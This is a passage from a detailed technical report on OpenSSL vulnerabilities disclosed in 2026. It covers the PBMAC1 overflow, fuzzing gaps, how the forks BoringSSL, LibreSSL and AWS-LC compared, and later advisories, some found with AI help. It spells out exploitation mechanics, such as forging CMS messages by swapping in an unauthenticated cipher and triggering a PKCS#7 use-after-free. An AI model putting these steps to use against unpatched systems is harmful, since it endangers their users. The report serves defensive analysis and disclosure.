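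The list of affected OpenSSL versions also grew when a later NVD analysis added 3.1 and 3.2, unsupported versions that the first had left out. Red Hat still shipped 3.2.2 in one of its products and issued its own fix.

Someone had published a proof of concept by 19 March, according to OpenCVE. A proof of concept may only crash a program, so this doesn't prove that anyone could take control. OpenCVE also shows that the bug was not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. It gives a statistical model's estimate of a 2.9% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

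### A key length taken from the file

A PKCS#12 file usually contains a message authentication code (MAC), which lets a program check that nobody has altered the file. To verify the MAC, OpenSSL derives a key from the user's password, recalculates the MAC and compares it with the one in the file.

With the older method, the derived key was normally as long as the chosen hash function's output. The longest hash OpenSSL supports produces 64 bytes, so a 64-byte buffer was always large enough.

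*Use of Password-Based Message Authentication Code 1 (PBMAC1) in PKCS #12 Syntax* (Kario, 2024) specified a newer method, PBMAC1, in May 2024. A month later, Belyavskiy added support for it to OpenSSL in *Implementation of the RFC 9579, PBMAC1 in PKCS#12* (2024). With PBMAC1, the file includes the intended key length. Belyavskiy's code used that length but kept the 64-byte buffer.

Suppose a file specifies a key length of 100 bytes. The derivation function, PBKDF2, can produce a key of any length by joining blocks. With SHA-256, each block is 32 bytes, so PBKDF2 generates four and uses the first 100 bytes. OpenSSL writes all 100 into the 64-byte buffer and overwrites the 36 bytes after it.

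The check was missing partly because the work was split between two functions. `pkcs12_gen_mac` creates the buffer and passes its address, but not its size, to `PBMAC1_PBKDF2_HMAC`. This second function reads the length from the file, writes the key, and then returns the length. `pkcs12_gen_mac` then checks that the length isn't negative, which is too late to prevent an overflow.

A check like the one that fixed Heartbleed would not have helped with either new bug. In Heartbleed, the stated length was false, so OpenSSL could detect the attack by comparing that length with the amount of data received. The stated length of an oversized IV is correct, and the key length in a PKCS#12 file sets how much new data to produce. In both cases, OpenSSL has to compare the length with the size of the buffer.

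The PBMAC1 code also repeated the type confusion from OpenSSL's early code. The salt, a value that PBKDF2 combines with the password, should be an OCTET STRING, but the format allows another type. Belyavskiy's code read it from an ASN1_TYPE without checking the tag. He made the same mistake in the command-line tool's code for printing the salt's length. Reviewers approved the code nine years after OpenSSL had fixed CVE-2015-0286, a bug of the same kind.

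The reviewers were probably Paul Dale and Mráz. *Implementation of the RFC 9579, PBMAC1 in PKCS#12* (beldmit, 2024; the username is Belyavskiy's), OpenSSL's record of the feature's documentation, lists them and belongs to the same pull request as the code. Mráz seems to have reviewed both changes that caused the two most serious January bugs, and he also wrote the fix for this one. This may reflect how much reviewing he does, but it shows that long experience with OpenSSL did not prevent either oversight.

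The PKCS#12 overflow is probably harder to exploit than the CMS one. The sender of a CMS message chooses the exact bytes of the IV, and OpenSSL copies them unchanged. In a PKCS#12 file, an attacker chooses how many bytes overflow, but their values come out of PBKDF2 and depend on the password.

### Why tests and fuzzing missed both bugs

Zelenka's commit included tests for AES-GCM with all three AES key sizes. Each test encrypted a message with OpenSSL and then decrypted it. OpenSSL chose an IV of a suitable length for the cipher, so the tests could never produce one that was too long.

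PBMAC1 had similar tests. AlmaLinux's *An interface to create PKCS #12 files in FIPS compliant way*, which reproduces the patches, includes tests that create a file and tests that open valid samples from the specification. OpenSSL sets the key length to the size of the hash when it creates a file, and the valid samples also have reasonable lengths. These tests confirmed that the feature worked with valid files but did not check how it handled an oversized length.

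A fuzzer can supply such lengths, but the `cms` target that OpenSSL shipped in 3.6.0 still never decrypted a message.

Zelenka's change made this gap harder to notice. He added AuthEnvelopedData to the general CMS decoder, so the existing fuzz target could start processing the new messages without being modified. A developer checking coverage would have seen fuzzing reach parts of the new feature, but it never reached the faulty function. None of the 26 files in the commit is in OpenSSL's fuzzing directory.

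The overflow happens before OpenSSL needs a valid key, so the developer could have written a suitable target without working out how to decrypt random messages. AddressSanitizer would have reported the first IV longer than 16 bytes.

The fuzzer would still have had to produce an unusually long IV. In Ustinov's test message, the IV is inside six nested structures, each of which has its own length field. If a mutation adds bytes to the IV without adjusting those lengths, the decoder will probably reject the message. A seed that already had a long IV would avoid this problem, but a developer who thought to write one might have found the bug without a fuzzer.

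The PKCS#12 overflow would have been much easier to reach. No target checked the MAC of a PKCS#12 file until 2026, but a rough calculation shows what one could have done. Suppose a fuzzer starts with a valid PBMAC1 file of 2,500 bytes that states a key length of 32. Each time, it replaces one random byte with a random value:

- It selects the byte with the key length once in 2,500 tries.
- Of the 256 possible values, the 63 from 65 to 127 make the key too long. Larger values count as negative numbers here.
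- The chance of an overflow is therefore 1/2,500 × 63/256, or about one in 10,000.

Even at a slow 100 inputs a second, the fuzzer would need less than two minutes on average to trigger the overflow. The altered file doesn't have to pass the integrity check, because the overflow occurs while OpenSSL is still calculating the MAC. Fuzzing missed this bug because nobody had connected a fuzzer to the code with a suitable starting file, not because the bug was hard to find.

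Where the code sits in OpenSSL therefore explains the missed bugs better than its age does. Both new features extended file and message formats that fuzzers and auditors had mostly left alone, and the features were tested just as poorly. Unlike the files from the 1990s, the new code went through review, but that did not make up for the missing tests.

### Hamza's independent report

Hamza, of Metadust, reported the PKCS#12 overflow on 14 October 2025, 33 days after AISLE did. OpenSSL had not yet published a fix from which Hamza could have learned of the bug. Fort and his colleague Petr Šimeček sent a follow-up report on 21 November.

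The advisory doesn't say what tools Hamza used, so the discovery isn't necessarily evidence for human-only review. By late 2025 an independent researcher could easily have used a language model, or could have written the fuzz target OpenSSL lacked.

Handling the two reports privately carried a risk for users. OpenSSL released the fix 138 days after AISLE's first report and 105 days after Hamza's. At least two parties had found the bug by mid-October, and any attacker who had also found it by then would have had more than three months to exploit it before users could install a fix.

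## Forks of OpenSSL that did not have the bugs

Several other libraries began as copies of OpenSSL. In 2014, the year of Heartbleed, Google started BoringSSL for its own products and OpenBSD's developers started LibreSSL. Amazon's AWS-LC came later and builds mainly on BoringSSL. BoringSSL and LibreSSL started with the same old files as OpenSSL, which allows a rough comparison of how the three projects handled them.

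The comparison favours the forks because AISLE compiled its list of twelve bugs by searching OpenSSL. The list could not include a bug that exists only in a fork.

None of the twelve bugs applied to BoringSSL, which confirms a claim repeated under Fort's January post. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) for January explains why each one did not apply. But LibreSSL had three of them.

### BoringSSL deleted the old code

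BoringSSL's developers gave two main reasons why it did not have the bugs. They said that OpenSSL had introduced eight of them after the fork, and that they had deleted the code affected by the other four when they started BoringSSL.

Two of these entries don't fit the file histories. BoringSSL dates the oldest bug, CVE-2026-22796, to after the fork, although it was in OpenSSL by May 1999. It also lists the OCB code as deleted in the initial fork, but the faulty lines date from 2015 to 2017, after the fork. BoringSSL is still unaffected by both bugs, because it has neither the PKCS#7 code in question nor OCB. Swapping the two entries doesn't change the totals. BoringSSL started with four of the twelve bugs, and the other eight date from after the fork.

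The forks avoided the eight newer bugs mostly because they lacked the affected features. BoringSSL, for example, avoided the High-severity overflow because it had no CMS code. Certificate compression is a fairer comparison because OpenSSL and BoringSSL both support it. BoringSSL's version, which Google's developers wrote themselves, correctly checks the uncompressed length.

The four older bugs say more about what the forks did differently:

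| Bug | In OpenSSL by | BoringSSL | LibreSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22796, PKCS#7 signature checking | May 1999 | Deleted in 2014 | Fixed in July 2015 |
| CVE-2025-69421, PKCS#12 decryption | 2000 | Deleted in 2014; now has its own small PKCS#12 reader | Still there in January 2026 |
| CVE-2025-68160, line-buffering filter | September 2000 | Deleted in 2014 with other VMS code | Deleted in May 2023 |
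| CVE-2026-22795, PKCS#12 parsing | 2014 | Deleted in 2014; now has its own small PKCS#12 reader | Still there in January 2026 |

*The date for CVE-2026-22795 is that of LibreSSL's copy of the file.*

BoringSSL's developers didn't need to know about these bugs to remove them. The same deletions protected BoringSSL from two more OpenSSL vulnerabilities later in the year. In June, BoringSSL (2026) reported that it had removed the code behind both in its initial fork. One was a High-severity memory error in PKCS#7 verification, and the other could make OpenSSL accept forged CMS messages. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) for April and its *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) for August also found that none of the listed bugs applied to BoringSSL.

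BoringSSL still has the ASN1_TYPE structure that caused the type confusion bugs, because it is part of the interface inherited from OpenSSL. After the January release, BoringSSL's developers checked the places where their library reads these values and found no type confusion. They didn't say what tools they used. The check must have been much easier than in OpenSSL, since little of BoringSSL's code still uses the structure.

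Stricter interfaces helped less than deleting code. *Check some ASN1_STRING types in crypto/x509* (Stark, 2022) added type checks to certificate code, but they wouldn't have stopped the January crashes anyway, because a program has to read the string structure to learn the string's type. If the "address" were really a boolean, the program would crash during that read.

### LibreSSL still had three of the bugs

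LibreSSL kept more of OpenSSL's old formats than BoringSSL did. The release notes for LibreSSL 4.3.2 list fixes that match three of the January vulnerabilities: the missing NULL check in PKCS#12 decryption, the type confusion in PKCS#12 parsing, and the type confusion in timestamps.

For timestamps, the notes cover only the function that reads the newer version of the certificate identifier. Miod's 2015 change, which also fixed the PKCS#7 bug, had probably already added the check to the function that reads the older version. Nothing in the notes matches the remaining seven bugs. All seven entered OpenSSL after LibreSSL split from it, so LibreSSL probably never had them, but its developers haven't published a list like BoringSSL's.

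LibreSSL's history of the file doesn't record whether miod told OpenSSL about the PKCS#7 fault in 2015. It lists two colleagues who approved the change, but no outside reporter. By contrast, an entry from May 2014 records that David Ramos had reported some missing NULL checks to both projects at the same time. So reports from outsiders could reach both teams, while a fault that a LibreSSL developer noticed alone could stay within LibreSSL.

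Fixes travelled faster from OpenSSL to LibreSSL when OpenSSL announced a vulnerability. LibreSSL adopted the two PKCS#12 fixes on the day of the January release, but it could miss fixes that OpenSSL didn't announce. In July 2025, tb rewrote a PKCS#7 function that could free the same memory twice, and noted in OpenBSD's log that it now matched OpenSSL 3's "new behavior". OpenSSL 3.0 came out in 2021, so LibreSSL may have been about four years behind.

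LibreSSL's developers had worked on these files while the type checks were missing. In June 2014 one of them reformatted the whole PKCS#7 file after spending "too long chasing a bug in here", but the type check was missing for another year. In July 2025 another fix came from tb, who found several memory leaks in the PKCS#7 and timestamp code, described in the log as "gruesome gore". One repaired function adds the certificate identifier to a timestamp, but the function that reads the newer version of that identifier still lacked its type check six months later. tb was looking for a different kind of fault, but was clearly suspicious of the code.

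LibreSSL also had one of the bugs AISLE found earlier, the 2009 memory error in the handling of password-protected CMS messages. LibreSSL's developers fixed it on 30 September 2025, the same day as OpenSSL, according to *LibreSSL 4.0.1, 4.1.1 released* (busterb, 2025).

LibreSSL 4.3.2 fixed another memory bug that was not on OpenSSL's list. An off-by-one error in the check on certificate chain length could overwrite four bytes on the heap. A malicious server could attack a client this way, but only if the client had set the maximum chain length to 32, the highest value allowed. The security company Calif.io reported the bug in collaboration with Anthropic's researchers and its AI model, Claude.

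### AWS-LC has PKCS#7 verification and bugs in it

Amazon doesn't appear to have published a response to the twelve January bugs. AWS-LC builds on BoringSSL, so it should have started without most of the old code. But it has a `PKCS7_verify` function, which BoringSSL had removed, so Amazon must have put at least that part back. CVE-2026-22796 is therefore the bug AWS-LC is least certain to have avoided, because it is in the code that checks PKCS#7 signatures.

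The function had serious faults of its own. In March 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced that one fault let an attacker bypass the check of the signer's certificate chain and another let an attacker bypass the signature check on messages with signed attributes. It also announced a timing leak in an encryption mode. *CVE-2026-3338* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the signature-check fault a CVSS score of 8.7 out of 10.

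OpenSSL's 1999 bug could crash a program that checked a PKCS#7 message, while AWS-LC's bug could make a program accept a message it should have rejected, which is usually worse. It is unclear whether Amazon wrote this code from scratch or adapted OpenSSL's, but restoring the deleted feature reintroduced the risk of implementing it incorrectly.

Two and a half weeks later, Amazon announced another fault, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-4428* (2026). A revoked certificate could still pass AWS-LC's revocation check. The fault affected only applications that had turned on the check and used revocation lists split into several parts.

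### The pyca/cryptography maintainers' complaint

Thirteen days before the January release, Paul Kehrer and Alex Gaynor announced that they wanted to depend less on OpenSSL. They maintain pyca/cryptography, a widely used encryption library for Python that has relied on OpenSSL for its algorithms. In *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* (2026), they credit OpenSSL with great improvements after Heartbleed, including code review and fuzzing, but they think it went wrong with version 3.0 in 2021.

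Their complaint about testing is the most relevant to the January bugs. They say OpenSSL's developers often fix bugs without adding a test, and the patches for the line-buffering filter, OCB and `dgst` did not add tests either. While developing version 3.0, the project published 19 pre-releases over 16 months and relied heavily on users to report what had broken.

They also say that OpenSSL's developers have become used to failing tests. Version 3.0.4 had a buffer overflow in RSA encryption that occurred only on processors with the AVX-512 instruction set. The automated tests crashed when they ran on such a machine and passed on others, so the developers apparently blamed the crashes on unreliable tests. Three years later, when Kehrer and Gaynor prepared a talk for OpenSSL's own conference, five of the ten latest changes had failing checks.

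The second complaint is that OpenSSL became more complex in version 3.0, when it began passing many settings to functions as lists of names and values instead of ordinary arguments. The compiler can then catch fewer mistakes, and programs get longer. In OpenSSL, one operation with ML-KEM, a key exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, takes 37 lines and six calls that can fail, compared with 19 lines and three such calls in BoringSSL.

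The providers introduced in version 3.0 let a program replace an algorithm at any moment, so OpenSSL needed extra locks and memory allocations for almost every operation. According to Kehrer and Gaynor, this made the library slower. For example, loading an elliptic curve key became five to eight times slower than in version 1.1.1, and is still three times slower after improvements. To recover some speed, OpenSSL's developers added caches and a complicated method of sharing memory, which led to new bugs.

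They call reading OpenSSL's source code "miserable" and say this isn't true of its forks. That judgement is subjective, but both of them know the library well, and code that is unpleasant to read probably gets less voluntary review.

The redesign can't explain the oldest bugs, which are two decades older, and none of the twelve is in the providers. But it may have helped the bugs escape notice because it took up reviewers' time. The Trail of Bits consultants, for example, spent most of their time on providers.

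Kehrer and Gaynor also reject lack of money as an excuse. They say OpenSSL's two organizations employ more software engineers than work full time on either BoringSSL or LibreSSL. But a smaller team can maintain a smaller library, and BoringSSL's team has fewer outside users to satisfy.

OpenSSL doesn't appear to have replied to the statement publicly. The only response Kehrer and Gaynor describe is an earlier one to their report about slow key loading. OpenSSL told them to expect some loss of speed in version 3 and not to count on a return to the old speed.

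In their own library, they have moved all parsing and certificate handling to Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and use OpenSSL only for the cryptographic algorithms. They say this made certificate parsing ten times faster and avoided several OpenSSL vulnerabilities.

Rust would have helped with most of the January bugs. A Rust program normally must check whether a value is a boolean or a string before reading it, and must explicitly handle a value that may be missing. That covers the three type confusions and the two NULL pointer dereferences. The four writes outside a buffer would normally have stopped the program instead of damaging memory. Rust would not have prevented the excessive memory use, the unencrypted OCB bytes or the cut-off `dgst` input.

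Kehrer and Gaynor will now add features that work only with the forks, starting with ML-KEM and a post-quantum signature method. They are also looking into replacing the copy of OpenSSL they ship with their library. If that succeeds, they will consider dropping support for OpenSSL altogether.

### What OpenSSL could have deleted

The line-buffering filter is the best argument for deletion. BoringSSL dropped it in 2014, and LibreSSL followed in 2023, removing 377 lines. In OpenSSL, by contrast, Levitte added the filter to every build in 2016 so that it would get the same changes as the rest of the BIO code, according to the project's history. The first attempt broke compilation because a header file still declared the filter only on VMS. *Fix build compilation failures* (Caswell, 2016) corrected this the same day.

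Levitte's reasoning was sensible, since code few people compile tends to decay. But acting on it put a faulty function on many more machines without making anyone more likely to notice the fault.

PKCS#7 is harder to remove because other software still depends on it. In December 2025, LibreSSL's developers had to add support for an old, incorrect way of handling PKCS#7 messages because PHP 8.5 exposed the setting for it. They complained in the log that secure boot, which checks signatures when a computer starts, had also adopted the format's oddities.

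LibreSSL's developers have run into this problem repeatedly. They deleted a PKCS#12 function, then restored it in March 2025 because a plugin for the e-book program Calibre needed it, according to OpenBSD's log. After they disabled another old interface, the function that creates PKCS#12 files stopped working properly, and they found out only through a Ruby library's tests. They also keep an outdated pair of encryption functions because one scripting language still offers them.

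Google can avoid most of these compromises. BoringSSL's README says the library is not for general use and advises other projects not to depend on it. Programs that use it ship their own copy, so Google can change an interface and update those programs to match. OpenSSL serves operating systems and thousands of applications that its developers don't control. If they dropped PKCS#7, some of those applications would stay on an old version, and others would switch to different code, which could have faults like those in AWS-LC.

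Few applications use the timestamp code, the line-buffering filter or the low-level OCB functions, so OpenSSL could still have removed them with little disruption. Removing these three and the old PKCS#7 interface would have eliminated four of the twelve bugs, all four rated Low. The two most serious bugs would have remained, because they were in the CMS and PKCS#12 code, which people still need.

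## What others found in OpenSSL later in 2026

Between March and early December 2026, OpenSSL announced at least 67 more vulnerabilities, over five times as many as in January. At least ten of them affect version 1.0.2, so AISLE's search had missed many old bugs. AISLE reported some of the new ones, but other people reported 27 of the 34 vulnerabilities in the three largest releases up to August.

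### The advisories from March to December

| Date | New CVEs | Severity | Reach 1.0.2 | Reported by | AI use stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 1 | Low | 0 | OpenSSL's Viktor Dukhovni | No |
| 7 April | 7 | 1 Moderate, 6 Low | 3 | AISLE (5 bugs) and nine other parties | No |
| 9 June | 18 | 1 High, 5 Moderate, 12 Low | 5 | Alex Gaynor of Anthropic (7), AISLE (2), Calif.io (1) and others | One credit names Claude |
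| Early August | 1 | Low | 0 | – | – |
| 13 August | 1 | Low | 0 | Trail of Bits | The credit names OpenAI |
| 25 August | 9 | 3 Moderate, 6 Low | 1 | Trail of Bits (4), Bhabani Sankar Das (2) and others | Two credits name OpenAI |
| 29 September | 14 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 12 Low | At least 1 | Laurent Gaffie of Secorizon (the High bug) | Not for the High bug |
| 10 November | 5 | Low | – | – | – |
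| 17 November | 3 | Low | – | – | – |
| 24 November | 4 | Low | 0 | Gaynor (1) | No |
| 1 December | 4 | 3 Moderate, 1 Low | – | – | – |

*A dash marks a detail missing from published summaries of the advisory. Several parties reported some of the bugs.*

The December release fixed four new bugs, which are listed in a French government notice, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026). Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts sixteen because version 4.1.1 also fixed the twelve Low bugs from November. 面's *OpenSSLの脆弱性* (2026), a post on the security blog of the Japanese company SIOS, reports that OpenSSL fixed the 1.0.2 branch at the same time, so at least one of the late bugs probably affects that branch too.

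In the April, June and late August advisories, 9 of the 34 vulnerabilities (26%) affect version 1.0.2, close to January's 3 of 12 (25%). The share fell from 3 of 7 in April to 1 of 9 in August. Old bugs may have been getting rarer, but searchers had also moved on to newer code. At least 11 of the year's later bugs are in QUIC, which OpenSSL has supported only since version 3.2.

OpenSSL's credits usually give a name and an employer but not a method. Only one names an AI model. Three more say that the reporter worked "in collaboration with OpenAI", without explaining what OpenAI contributed. An employer's name is weak evidence of how a bug was found. For example, June's credits list Guido Vranken, who found CVE-2016-2105 as an independent researcher, as a member of AISLE's staff. He may have found the bug credited to him in June with AISLE's system, with his own fuzzers or by reading the code.

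### A use-after-free in PKCS#7 verification

June's High-severity bug, CVE-2026-45447, is in `PKCS7_verify`, which applications call to check a signed PKCS#7 message. Thai Duong of the security company Calif.io reported it on 27 April "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", according to OpenSSL (2026).

The bug is a use-after-free, meaning that a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. By then the program may have stored something else there, and an attacker who can influence what is stored may be able to do more than crash the program.

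A signed message contains a list of the hash algorithms that its signers used. An attack exploits this list:

1. The attacker sends a message in which the list is present but empty. In ASN.1, an empty list of this kind is just the two bytes 31 00.
2. The application puts the signed content in a BIO, OpenSSL's object for reading and writing data, and passes it to `PKCS7_verify`. The application still owns this BIO and expects to free it later.
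3. `PKCS7_verify` frees the BIO by mistake.
4. The application tries to free the BIO as usual, although it no longer exists.

OpenSSL's advisory doesn't explain the mistake in step 3, but the way BIO chains work suggests a cause. The function normally puts a hashing filter in front of the application's BIO for each algorithm in the list. When it finishes, it detaches the application's BIO and frees the filters. With an empty list there are no filters, so the application's BIO is the whole chain, and the function probably frees it.

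The result may be a crash, damaged memory or possibly an attacker's code running on the machine. Applications that use the newer CMS functions are safe.

It is harder to explain why this bug was missed than it is for most of the later finds. It affects OpenSSL 1.0.2, so it is probably at least eleven years old. In January, OpenSSL fixed a less serious fault in the same signature check, and Bob Beck searched for similar ones. Three months later, Duong reported this bug, a few function calls away from the January fault.

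Beck's search was very unlikely to catch the `PKCS7_verify` bug, because he was looking for unchecked types. To find this bug, a reader has to work out which code owns an object at the end of the function, in a case that normal messages never produce. A fuzzer with a sanitizer would have detected the failure at once if its target had verified PKCS#7 messages and supplied its own BIO.

### One function, two faults

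AISLE also missed a bug in a function where it had already found one. The function, `kek_unwrap_key`, handles CMS messages that the sender encrypted with a password. Such a message contains a random key for the content, and the sender has "wrapped" this key, or encrypted it, with another key derived from the password. `kek_unwrap_key` decrypts the wrapped key and checks the result, which should consist of:

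- one byte with the key's length
- three check bytes, each the inverse of one of the first three bytes of the key
- the key itself, followed by padding

The bug AISLE found, CVE-2025-9230, was in the length check. The key and the four bytes before it have to fit in the decrypted data, so the function should have added 4 to the key's stated length before comparing it with the length of the data. It subtracted 4 instead, which made the check too lenient by 8 bytes. OpenSSL corrected this line in September 2025.

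The second bug, CVE-2026-9076, is a few lines earlier, in the comparison of the check bytes. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN607* (2026), which reprints OpenSSL's June advisory, places the bug in the same function. The function has to read seven bytes to compare the three check bytes with the key. It requires a minimum amount of data, but calculates that minimum from the cipher's block length. This works for AES, which has 16-byte blocks. But the message specifies the cipher, and an attacker can choose a stream cipher, which has no such blocks, making the minimum too small. With three bytes of wrapped key, for example, the function reads four bytes past the end.

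This rarely does harm. The attacker never sees the extra bytes, and the program crashes only if the memory after them is inaccessible. OpenSSL rated the bug Low. The function dates from 2009. The second bug also affects OpenSSL 1.0.2, so it may be as old as the first.

AISLE reported the first fault in August 2025. Bhabani Sankar Das reported the second on 16 May 2026, and Haruki Oyama of Waseda University also reported it four days later. By then, AISLE's system had analysed the function, the maintainers had checked and applied a fix, and anyone else could see from the public advisory where to look. AISLE hasn't published enough to tell whether its system overlooked the second fault or raised it and then discarded it during triage.

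### New faults beside the January ones

Several later bugs are in features where AISLE had found one of the January bugs:

| Feature | January bug | Later bug | First report of the later bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthEnvelopedData messages | IV too long (CVE-2025-15467) | Unsuitable cipher or tag length accepted (CVE-2026-34182) | Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada, 12 March |
| PBMAC1 in PKCS#12 files | Key too long (CVE-2025-11187) | Key too short (CVE-2026-34181) | Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat, 2 March |
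| OCB encryption | Last bytes unprotected (CVE-2025-69418) | IV ignored (CVE-2026-45445) | Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, 16 April |
| OCB encryption | Same | Tag unchecked on empty messages (CVE-2026-75803) | Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology, 19 July |

AuthEnvelopedData messages are meant to let the recipient detect changes, but OpenSSL didn't check that the cipher named in the message could do this. An attacker who intercepts one genuine message can exploit the gap as follows:

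1. The attacker leaves the wrapped key untouched, so the victim's private key will still unwrap it.
2. They change the cipher's name from AES-GCM to AES-256-OFB, which has no tag, and put in an IV and encrypted data of their own.
3. OpenSSL decrypts this data with the genuine key, never looks at the tag, and reports success.

The attacker doesn't know the key. But if the application reveals whether each decryption worked, they can send many altered messages and learn enough to do much of what they could do with the key.

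Another attack keeps AES-GCM but shortens the tag, which is normally up to 16 bytes, to a single byte. The attacker can then try each of the 256 possible values until OpenSSL accepts the forged message.

Jan Lübbe had reported a similar bug in February, when he found that OpenSSL accepted an authenticated cipher in an unauthenticated message. Manizada reported this bug, the reverse case, a month later. Gaynor, Ying Dong and Haiyang Huang each reported it too before OpenSSL released a fix, 89 days after Manizada's report. Neither attack misuses memory, so a fuzzer with a sanitizer would not have detected either one.

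The PBMAC1 bug is a similar reversal. January's fix blocked keys that were too long, but the code still accepted a file that specified a one-byte key. An attacker who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing that byte and getting OpenSSL to accept a forged file. A service that relies on the password to authenticate such files could then accept the attacker's certificate and private key.

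The OCB bug that Gaynor reported is more serious for anyone it affects. If an application encrypts with the `EVP_Cipher` function, OpenSSL discards the IV and uses the same starting value for every message under that key. An attacker may then learn about the contents by comparing encrypted messages. The authentication tag can also stop depending on the message, which lets an attacker who captures one message forge any other. OpenSSL's documentation advises applications not to use this function, which limits the damage.

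*OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, by Mráz (2026) describes another type confusion like January's. CVE-2026-63076 is in CMP, a protocol for requesting and managing certificates. The code checked that a value was not NULL, then treated it as an ASN.1 string without checking its type. Beck had scanned for exactly this mistake in January, but here the code got the value from a helper function that returns the type and an address separately, so a text search for the names of the ASN1_TYPE union's members would not have found it.

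### An old bug in the TLS code

CVE-2026-84782, the High-severity bug from September, is one of the oldest bugs found later in 2026. It is in DTLS, the version of TLS for unreliable networks, not in a neglected file format. Auditors had concentrated on OpenSSL's TLS code, and two fuzz targets test DTLS.

The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) describes a bug in how OpenSSL resends DTLS messages. DTLS splits large messages into fragments when it sets up a connection. If the network can't accept more data, OpenSSL pauses partway through a message and continues later. It also resends an earlier message if no reply arrives before a timer runs out. When the timer ran out during a pause, OpenSSL started the resend from the paused message's position instead of from the beginning. It then sent leftover bytes from the larger message under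 the wrong label, and could read past the end of the buffer.

The other side may then receive parts of the program's memory unencrypted, as in Heartbleed. But OpenSSL hasn't said whether an attacker can make a resend coincide with a pause, and in September there were no reports of attacks.

Like the overflow in the line-buffering filter, this fault occurs only when a write stops partway, which a fuzz target would have to simulate deliberately. A bug of this kind can therefore survive years of audits and fuzzing. This one affects versions as far back as 1.0.2.

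The only August bug that affects OpenSSL 1.0.2 is also in DTLS. Amazon Web Services reported that OpenSSL kept a whole 16-kilobyte buffer for each small message that arrived too early, up to 100 per connection. An attacker could make a server hold about 1.7 MB in memory by sending roughly 1.4 KB.

### Finds with no AI stated

The credits for 17 of the 34 vulnerabilities in the April, June and late August advisories don't mention an AI system, AISLE, Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of these 17 bugs are old or fairly serious.

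Simo Sorce of Red Hat reported CVE-2026-31790 on 23 February. It was the only bug rated above Low in the April advisory (OpenSSL, 2026). The affected code creates a random secret, encrypts it with the other side's RSA public key and sends the result. The encryption function returns the number of bytes it wrote, or −1 if it fails. The calling code checked only that the return value wasn't 0, so it treated −1 as success.

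An attacker could cause such a failure by supplying an invalid public key. The application would then send whatever its output buffer already contained, possibly including sensitive data. The fault was also in OpenSSL's FIPS module, the part meant to meet the US government's cryptographic standard. The fault is visible in one line, but only to a reader who knows how the encryption function reports errors.

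Frank Buss reported CVE-2026-34180, a fault in the ASN.1 decoder, three days after the January release. A single value larger than 2 GB triggers it, and it affects versions as old as 1.0.2. Zehua Qiao and Jinwen He reported another old bug, CVE-2026-7383, in a function that converts text. The function calculated its output size as a 32-bit number. At four bytes per character, 2³⁰ characters need 2³² bytes, one more than such a number can hold. The size wrapped around to zero, so OpenSSL reserved one byte and then wrote several gigabytes. A fuzzer with ordinary size limits would never generate inputs large enough to trigger either bug.

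The people who found the 17 bugs may have had help from AI. By 2026 anyone could ask a language model to read OpenSSL's code, and reporters don't have to tell OpenSSL how they found a bug. So 17 is closer to a maximum for bugs found without AI than to an estimate, although people may also have found some of the other bugs mainly by reading the code.

Trail of Bits consultants audited OpenSSL in 2023, and the firm's staff reported at least five vulnerabilities in 2026. Three of the five credits mention OpenAI, including the one for a QUIC bug that OpenSSL (2026) announced on 13 August. At least one of the five, a buffer overflow in CMS decryption (CVE-2026-63072), already existed during the 2023 audit, but CMS wasn't on the consultants' list of code to review. The firm's better results in 2026 may be due partly to AI and partly to the choice of code.

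### Six reports of one missing check

CVE-2026-28389 is a NULL pointer dereference in CMS decryption. The encrypted message names an algorithm and can add parameters for it. The parameters are optional, but OpenSSL read them without checking that they were there. The fault affects 1.0.2, and nobody is known to have reported it before 2026. Then six parties did so within 45 days:

- Nathan Sportsman of Praetorian, on 13 February
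- Daniel Rhea, on 25 February
- Jaeho Nam of Seoul National University, on 15 March
- Muhammad Daffa, on 26 March
- three researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, on 27 March
- Joshua Rogers of AISLE, on 30 March

AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since August 2025 but was the last to report the fault. It may have noticed the fault earlier without reporting it, but it had sent its previous reports to OpenSSL quickly.

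After January, independent reporters found the same vulnerability more often. One of the 12 vulnerabilities in January had more than one independent reporter, compared with 12 of the 34 in the April, June and late August advisories. Four parties reported CVE-2026-28390, another missing check in CMS decryption, within six days.

Better and cheaper tools probably explain part of this, since many people could now have a model read the whole library. Publicity is another likely cause, because the January release revealed that OpenSSL's message formats contained old, simple bugs, and each later advisory gave people a more exact description to work from.

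The CMS bugs show how one report can lead to others. On 7 April, OpenSSL published fixes for CVE-2026-28389 and CVE-2026-28390, which affect two of the ways a CMS message can deliver its key. The code for passwords, another way to deliver the key, had the same mistake with a different optional field. Mayank Jangid and Kushal Khemka reported that bug, CVE-2026-42766, 13 days after the April release, and three more parties reported it in May. It is unknown whether they started from the April advisory, but the search would have been easy for anyone who did. OpenSSL's developers could have done the same search before April, as Beck had for January's type checks.

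### Why the overlap can't show how many bugs remain

Researchers might try to use independent reports of the same bug to estimate how many other bugs exist. The usual method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If a quarter do, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

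For bugs, two people search the same code separately. If one finds *a* bugs, the other finds *b*, and *m* bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose one person finds 20 bugs and a second person finds 15, including 5 of the first person's 20. The second person has found a quarter of the first person's bugs. If the second person is equally good at finding the other bugs, 15 is a quarter of the total, so there are 60. Together the two people found 30 different bugs, so about 30 remain.

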